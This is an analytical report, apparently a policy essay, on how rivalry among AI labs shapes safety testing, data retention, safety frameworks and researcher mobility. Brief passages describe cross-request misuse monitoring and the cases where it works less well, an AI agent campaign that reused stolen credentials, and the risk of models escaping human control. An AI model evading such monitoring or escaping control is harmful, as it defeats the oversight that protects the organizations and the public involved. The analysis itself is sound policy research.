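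Customers' freedom to leave also adds to the pressure to move quickly. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, about 44 times its signed future business, and it owes much of that money even if its customers use little of the computing. It told investors that it must grow quickly to pay. By Mowshowitz's reading, it also told them that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Many safety researchers consider that one of the most dangerous steps a lab could take, so the competition that limits Anthropic also gives it a commercial reason to take that risk.

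### How Google responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it widely. CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff at a December 2022 meeting that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's, so the company had to be more conservative.

Google's caution did not last. Its management declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved staff from several departments into developing AI products. One of them was Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content, according to Search Engine Journal. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of AI products and proposed to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. That March, Google opened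 Bard, a chatbot that first ran on a version of LaMDA, to the public.

Google's response to ChatGPT is good evidence that a rival ended a company's restraint. Google had the technology and a stated reason for holding it back, and it changed its rules soon after ChatGPT launched. But its caution was partly about protecting its reputation, so it did not necessarily override a judgment that the model was unsafe.

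### Shorter tests and late safety reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but now had days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a schedule of a few days would have missed them.

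People involved in the testing said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The article adds that the shorter testing schedule applied to a model called o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, but the testers described the work as less thorough.

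The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests is stronger than the evidence about why it did so. GPT-4 is a single case and may have had an unusually long schedule, but a drop from six months to days is too large for ordinary variation to explain. Testers would know how much time they had, but the managers who set the schedule know more about the reasons, and OpenAI did not blame competitors. All of the later coverage relies on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

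Labs have also released models before publishing the safety reports that describe their tests. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Before the report appeared, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model but had not published a report because the release was "experimental". She said Google was launching models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry, but she did not give this as the reason for the missing report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

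### OpenAI's code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which did better than OpenAI's models on many tests. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said after using it for two hours that he was not going back to ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. On December 1 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told them to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous AI agents. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the memo, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited people who knew of it.

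In the memo, Altman acknowledged Google's progress, so the link to a rival is much better documented here than in the reports about testing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, downplayed the alarm, telling a conference that many businesses do this from time to time to sharpen their focus. He did not deny that OpenAI had moved resources, and said it would soon release a series of products.

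OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason it came out that week. This is plausible, since a new model takes months to build and a memo could bring its launch forward by only days or weeks. The code red shows that a rival's model can change a lab's priorities almost overnight. But moving engineers to ChatGPT does not necessarily weaken safety tests. OpenAI also responded to Google's success by delaying agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot when they go wrong.

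### The reversal on zero data retention

Under zero data retention, an AI company does not store the prompts a business sends or the answers it gets back. Many banks, hospitals and law firms cannot easily use a model without this option. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, as the company explained in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days from both Claude Fable 5, which it sold generally, and Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to approved partners.

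Anthropic's reason was safety. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company's older screening under zero data retention checks each request separately, so an attacker can hide a harmful project by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone asking about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Attackers may also reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version works. In September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

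Customers objected to the data retention rule at once. By June 10 Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests because it did not want to expose its secret questions. Anthropic had expected objections, and wrote in a risk report that August that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

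On August 19, OpenAI instead promised zero data retention for its own most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across requests without showing OpenAI the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic would let customers keep the 30 days of data on cloud infrastructure they control. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at the end of August, it also let eligible customers use zero data retention until its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready.

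OpenAI's announcement cannot explain the new system's design. Reuters' source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, and such a system takes longer than a day to design. The temporary return of zero data retention is a likelier effect of OpenAI's offer, because it required little engineering and gave customers a reason not to switch while they waited. But the date of that decision is not public, and customers had been asking for the option since June.

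The background threat of losing customers to a rival probably mattered more than any one announcement. Anthropic named that threat in its risk report before OpenAI had announced anything. Without competitors, a bank that wanted the best model would have had to accept Anthropic's rule or keep using Anthropic's older models, and Anthropic could have waited longer for the bank to decide. Some pressure would have remained, because confidentiality rules bind banks and hospitals however many AI companies there are.

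In the short run, customers pushed Anthropic to exempt some businesses from 30-day storage of their requests, a safeguard it had called essential. Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 for about twelve weeks before the new system entered public beta on November 25. During those weeks, Anthropic could not search their past requests for attacks spread over several conversations. It kept its real-time filters and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exemption covers only customers' internal business applications, and 30-day storage remains the default for everyone else.

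The later effect is more favorable to safety. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated software still examines activity over time, but the customer holds the data and the encryption keys, and the customer's own staff review any warnings. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally accepted the case for monitoring but objected to who stored the data and who could read it. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its clients and amend their contracts, and some rules restrict who may see legal or medical material. This is Anthropic's own account of a product it wants to sell, but the design closely fits those objections.

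Both Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to watch for attacks across many requests, which ordinary zero data retention did not allow. Competition for customers produced more monitoring than businesses had before June, and more privacy than Anthropic first offered. The arrangement probably works best when a thief has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It would work less well if the customer's own staff were the attackers, since Anthropic employees no longer review the warnings. As of August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or explained how its software could scan data that the company says it cannot see.

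Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, concludes that business customers are starting to influence how labs design their safety systems. They used that influence to protect their own data, as one would expect, since an attack on someone else would do them little harm. Consumers have sometimes rewarded restraint, as when Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

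### Models that labs held back

Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model partly because it did not want to start a race, and ChatGPT's launch removed that reason. But Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023, and no published plan shows how much longer it would have waited without ChatGPT.

Anthropic's Mythos models are a clearer case of restraint lasting under competition. Anthropic limits them to vetted organizations because of their abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in August and Mythos 5.2 in November. All three were still restricted in November, even though OpenAI had by then launched Astra, which Willing describes as having "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic also sells the closely related Fable models to everyone, which limits the business it loses through the restriction, because fewer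 customers who want a very capable Claude model have a reason to leave for OpenAI.

In August Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Labs always have a model for some time before they release it, so this alone isn't evidence of restraint.

The US government, not competition, caused the year's most abrupt withdrawal and determined how long it lasted. In June the government used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model off the market entirely, as CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reported. The model came back on July 1, when the government allowed it. In November Anthropic voluntarily put off training its next model, but as part of a wider effort to get all the labs to slow down.

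## Safety policies that follow what rivals do

Labs make each release decision under immediate pressure. Safety frameworks are meant to settle part of that decision in advance, but rivals' actions can lead a company to tighten or loosen its framework.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By October 2025 thirteen organizations had one, including all five main American labs, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit.

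Amodei's claim that the other companies followed within a few months is true only of OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023. Google DeepMind took eight months, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took about seventeen.

Commitments made at government summits explain much of the later wave of safety frameworks. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris. All three had signed the Seoul pledge, so they were probably meeting a deadline rather than copying one another.

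But the governments had heard about the idea from a company, Anthropic, whose policy Dario Amodei presented at the first summit, in Britain in 2023 (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). The idea was not entirely Anthropic's, since METR had introduced the concept that same year, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR rather than Anthropic. Similar documents might therefore have appeared without Anthropic, though probably later.

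Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the contents of other companies' safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Some of that similarity may come from METR's proposal or the wording of the Seoul pledge.

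California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office. Most of the thirteen companies had a framework before either applied, so these rules cannot explain why companies first wrote them, but they do make the frameworks hard to withdraw. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both sets of rules and kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

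California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. At Anthropic's November 2026 run rate, that is about six and a half minutes of revenue. The bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine. The rule may also discourage companies from making specific promises that they could be fined for breaking.

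### Clauses that let a company do less

Companies often measure a model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to some baseline, such as a world with only search engines and textbooks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies had begun, explicitly or implicitly, to use competitors' models as the baseline. If a rival has already released something equally dangerous with weaker safeguards, the reasoning goes, a company adds little danger by weakening its own. These were the provisions in October 2025:

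| Company | First included | How rivals' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023, broadened October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, changed September 2025 | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
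| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counts only the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |

Anthropic's first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. The October 2024 version dropped both limits, but Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added its own clause in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Anthropic was first to publish both a framework and such a clause, but that order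 is weak evidence that it deserves credit for the spread of frameworks or blame for the spread of the clauses.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 text was the broadest. The company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might "depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", which would have made the whole framework conditional on other companies. It removed that line in September but kept the narrower provision on security and a statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

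Meta's test could be the most lenient. If two companies each had a model that could help someone build the same weapon, the test, read literally, would count neither model as critical, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

The clauses make the most sense for safeguards against model theft. Protecting a model from a determined government is expensive, and it achieves little if that government can download an equally capable model for free. The EU's code of practice appears to allow this kind of comparison for security, but is less clear about other safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that other industries rarely reason this way. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

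### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause responsibly, a company must make three judgments. The first is whether its rival's model has passed the danger threshold, which is hard to establish even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, designed mainly to stop people from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, without having determined whether the model needed them. Labs occasionally test one another's models, but a company may have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates its rival's model, it will relax its own safeguards for no reason.

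The company must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot detect all of them by using the model. Two companies can also get the same protection from different techniques, so a rival that lacks a particular filter may still be as well protected. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can rigorously measure even their own safeguards.

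Finally, the company must judge that relaxing would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if criminals know about the rival's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from combining the two models. But criminals might know only the more famous model, or might combine models with different strengths.

For accidents, the reasoning usually fails because harm rises with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 100 million users and gives one in a million of them dangerous medical advice each week, or 100 cases. A more careful company has 300 million users and a rate of one in ten million, or 30 cases. If the careful company relaxes to its rival's standard, its own cases rise to 300 and the total rises from 130 to 400, even though its chatbot is no worse than its rival's. The risk of losing control of a model also rises with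 the number of models. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%, and two escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

Competition makes all these judgments less reliable, because a company that wants to release sooner has a motive to think its rival's model dangerous and its rival's safeguards poor. If it judges wrongly, it may also face lawsuits, and a company that had removed a safeguard would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable.

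### How small steps add up

Suppose two companies take turns revising their frameworks, and each revision accepts 5% more risk than the rival's last one. Each increase looks too small to matter, but they compound, so the accepted risk is 28% higher after five revisions, 63% higher after ten, and more than double after fifteen. Ten revisions would not take long, since Anthropic alone published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Many of its changes, however, were minor or made the policy stricter. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a standard and several others follow at once.

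OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it would relax its safeguards in response to a rival only after rigorously confirming what the rival had done, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

If every company followed the rule about staying more protective, the weakest safeguards in the industry would not get weaker, because the company that had them could not use a rival as an excuse. The other companies could still weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly better than the weakest. If only OpenAI follows the rule, safeguards still erode, but more slowly. Suppose the rival accepts 5% more risk than OpenAI each time it revises its policy, and OpenAI then settles 1% below the rival. After five revisions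 by each company, OpenAI's accepted risk is about 21% higher than at the start.

OpenAI's promise to avoid a meaningful increase in risk does not prevent this, because OpenAI would judge each change against a level that the rival had already raised. Public announcements would at least let outsiders add up the changes. A fixed baseline would work better, because a competitor's dangerous release would not make the test easier to pass. OpenAI already uses one for biological and chemical weapons, where it asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

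### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed language describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separated the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

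The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for what its rivals might do rather than reacting to a particular decision by one of them.

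Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would bring expensive requirements or even a pause. The timing fits this explanation. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. That ability was a threshold in the old policy, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

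Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund agree that the old promise was conditional, but say Anthropic let people believe it was binding. They also think the change reversed Anthropic's starting point, from strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones to weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

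An appendix to the current policy gives Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors, the first two of which concern models that have crossed the new threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
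- If all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first promise comes closer than anything else in these frameworks to stating what a lab would do without rivals. Anthropic says that it would wait if it had a secure lead, but might not if it had close competitors. Because Anthropic wrote this into its own rules, it is strong evidence that rivalry weakened a commitment. It is weaker evidence that rivalry changed Anthropic's behavior, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever have paused under the old policy.

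Neither of the first two promises seems likely to apply now. OpenAI's best models are about level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic does not have a clear lead, and it would be hard to show that every serious competitor has a strong safety case. This began to matter in practice on November 10, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the new threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic must now log and monitor all its critical AI development work, among other measures.

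Outsiders cannot fully check the decision, partly because of rivalry. Anthropic removed some of its evidence from the public version of its August risk report because the information could speed up other developers. METR read the full version and calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was already 1.97 times as fast as normal, just short of the threshold of two times. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

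At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, it had added a sentence to its policy making clear that it remained free to do this. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to, but its competitors then have less reason to expect restraint and plan around it.

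### What critics and defenders say about the change

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favorably. Their main worry was that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause under the old policy would also have been a dramatic warning to governments, and a report that admits to high risk while defending a release will not warn them in the same way. They added that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

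In the end they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it chose to proceed. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also grades itself on a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of them in October, almost three months early. The goal was an automated system meant to find weaknesses in Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to look for them.

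Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for creating the competition that Anthropic cites. He told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*) that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until early June, concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. These findings do not show that Anthropic caused the others to retreat. Anthropic's rewrite cannot explain OpenAI's competitor clause,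 which OpenAI adopted ten months earlier. All four companies were under similar commercial pressure, which could have led each to retreat independently.

### Whether the labs have become more alike

If the race to the top worked well, the best safety practices would spread to every company. Stelling and colleagues measured how far this had happened in 2025 by scoring twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have more than doubled their scores by copying competitors.

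Some of the practices they had not copied look inexpensive. Anthropic has had an executive responsible for its safety policy since 2023, and two years later Stelling and colleagues found no similar position in any other company's framework. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Cost can hardly explain these gaps, so customers, recruits and journalists probably don't care enough about these practices to make copying them worthwhile. But the scores measure only what companies put in writing, and a company could have a risk officer its framework does not mention.

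The Future of Life Institute's index also covers what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using public information and a survey that five of the companies answered. The "risk assessment" grade covers the tests that companies ran, and the "current harms" grade covers safety benchmark results, lawsuits and other incidents.

| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall score, out of 4.3 |
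|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | D- | F | 0.65 |

Companies with better frameworks generally behave better too, which suggests that the frameworks are not just for show. The connection may be weaker than it looks, because the same panel graded everything and companies that publish more give graders more to credit. Grades for current harms also depend partly on how many people use a product and what they use it for.

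The three leading labs have come to test for dangerous capabilities in similar ways. All three run structured tests, use outside testers and reward people who find flaws, and the reviewers thought that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic with a wider range of tests. This fits Amodei's theory, although new laws and outside evaluators were also pushing the labs in the same direction. The three often shared the weaknesses that the reviewers found. None of the companies had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed.

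The gap between the leaders and xAI has grown. Between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, xAI fell from a D to an F, while Anthropic stayed at a C+. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in its framework to release decisions. xAI's decline is consistent with some models of racing, which predict that a lab that has fallen behind will take more risks to catch up, but Meta also trails the leaders, and its grade rose from a D to a D+ over the same period.

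## Researchers who move between labs

A lab's own researchers see much more than the outside experts who grade its safety framework, and the lab cannot train a new model without those researchers. Any who object to what they see could leave for one of several rivals that would like to hire them. The option to leave could therefore constrain a lab where its published policy does not.

### How the option to leave could discipline a lab

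If a researcher tells her manager that a model needs another month of testing, the manager has to weigh the delay against the risk that she will quit. That risk is serious because few people know how to train a frontier model. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that bidding in 2025 raised pay for the most sought-after researchers to hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such people. Much of this pressure comes from rivals, because if there were only one frontier lab, a researcher who quit would have to give up frontier work.

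A researcher's threat to leave can still fail. The rival may test its models for no longer than her own lab does, or she may not want to give up her unvested stock. If she leaves without giving a reason, her managers may assume she wanted more money. They can also pay her to stay. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra stock, to keep them from joining a startup founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). A researcher with an outside offer can bargain for money or a change in policy, and a rich company will usually find it easier to give her money.

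A researcher's threat to leave depends partly on how soon she could start work elsewhere. A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a competitor for a set period after they leave. California bans these agreements, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024 but dropped the effort in September 2025, according to Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*, so American researchers still depend on state law.

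DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that people working on models such as Gemini often face six-month restrictions, and that senior researchers may face a year. Some spend that time on "garden leave", with full pay and no work. The lead in AI changes so quickly that much of what a senior researcher knew would be out of date by the time she could start at a rival, so her departure would hurt DeepMind less.

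Britain may shorten the wait. In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on options that included limiting the length of non-competes and banning them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) favored a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. Leading AI researchers would earn more than any likely threshold, so this proposal would at most shorten their non-competes.

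### What the hiring data measure

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of each company's recruits were still there at the end of their second year. It found 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. It also found that engineers were 8 times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

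These figures describe 2023 and 2024, before Meta's big recruiting drive and before OpenAI lost its lead. They cover all employees, not just researchers, and profiles sometimes list outdated jobs or wrong dates. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and could not separate Meta's AI staff from its other employees. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. SignalFire promotes its data to the startups it invests in, so it has a commercial reason to publish striking numbers.

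Company size can distort a ratio such as 8 to 1. In an invented example, Lab A has 4,000 engineers and Lab B has 500. If 2% of the engineers at each lab move to the other in one year, 80 people go from A to B and 10 go from B to A. The ratio is 8 to 1 in B's favor, although engineers at the two labs are equally likely to switch.

If the ratio already allows for size, an engineer at A is 8 times as likely to switch as one at B. If 2% of B's engineers move to A, 16% of A's move to B, which is 640 people, more than B's whole staff. SignalFire's phrase "8 times more likely" fits this second reading, but it also wrote that DeepMind's larger staff made some of the imbalance unsurprising, which fits the first. Small numbers would also make the ratio unstable. If 40 people had moved one way and 5 the other, one more person in the smaller group would have cut the ratio from 8 to below 7.

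A newer analysis covers more companies. Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. It excluded managers, executives and interns, and probably missed some people who have no public profile. Zeki Data (2025) calls its data the most accurate of its kind, but the company has a product to sell. The results appear in Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*:

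| Company | Period | People hired for each one who left | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |

Growth alone can produce large differences in these ratios, even between labs whose staff are equally content. Suppose two labs each start a year with 100 staff and lose 10. To grow by 27%, a lab must hire 37 people, for a ratio of 3.7, while growing by 152% takes 162 hires, for a ratio of 16.2.

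However, growth does not explain the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that grows by 97% while hiring 5.7 people for each one who leaves must lose about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year. With Anthropic's figures, the loss is about 7. This calculation is rough because it combines growth rates averaged over several years with hiring ratios for 2025, but like SignalFire's retention figures, it suggests that Anthropic keeps more of its staff. Anthropic's staff were also newer on average, and people seldom leave in their first few months.

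DeepMind's decline is harder to dismiss, because the company was still growing when its ratio fell. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, and some founded companies.

DeepMind probably ended the year with more specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, although Zeki also described a net loss of this expertise. These were the specialties of 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

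### Why people move

Pay is the most visible reason researchers move between labs. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. The packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars and, in some cases, billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match them, saying that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached and that his employees were staying anyway. Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

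Stock may now matter more than salary to researchers choosing a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to go public, and some researchers want to own a stake before that happens. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. His concern matters for the race to the top, because hiring people who join for the stock tells a lab little about whether its safety practices attract researchers.

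Researchers left Thinking Machines Lab for several reasons. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the startup, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In January 2026, three members of its founding team returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The startup also had less computing power than the big labs, and its unclear product plans had frustrated some of its staff.

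Other researchers left because they wanted more freedom. OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT as competition from Google and Anthropic grew, and several senior people quit over the change, including Jerry Tworek, its vice president of research (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). Competition also pushed DeepMind toward its products, and some researchers left as a result. Employees told Fortune that the lab had become more focused on Gemini and less on open-ended science.

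The best-documented departure over safety is Jan Leike's. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems from doing harm. Both left in May 2024, and Leike joined Anthropic after criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him to Anthropic that August. He wanted to focus on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, but told colleagues he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment work.

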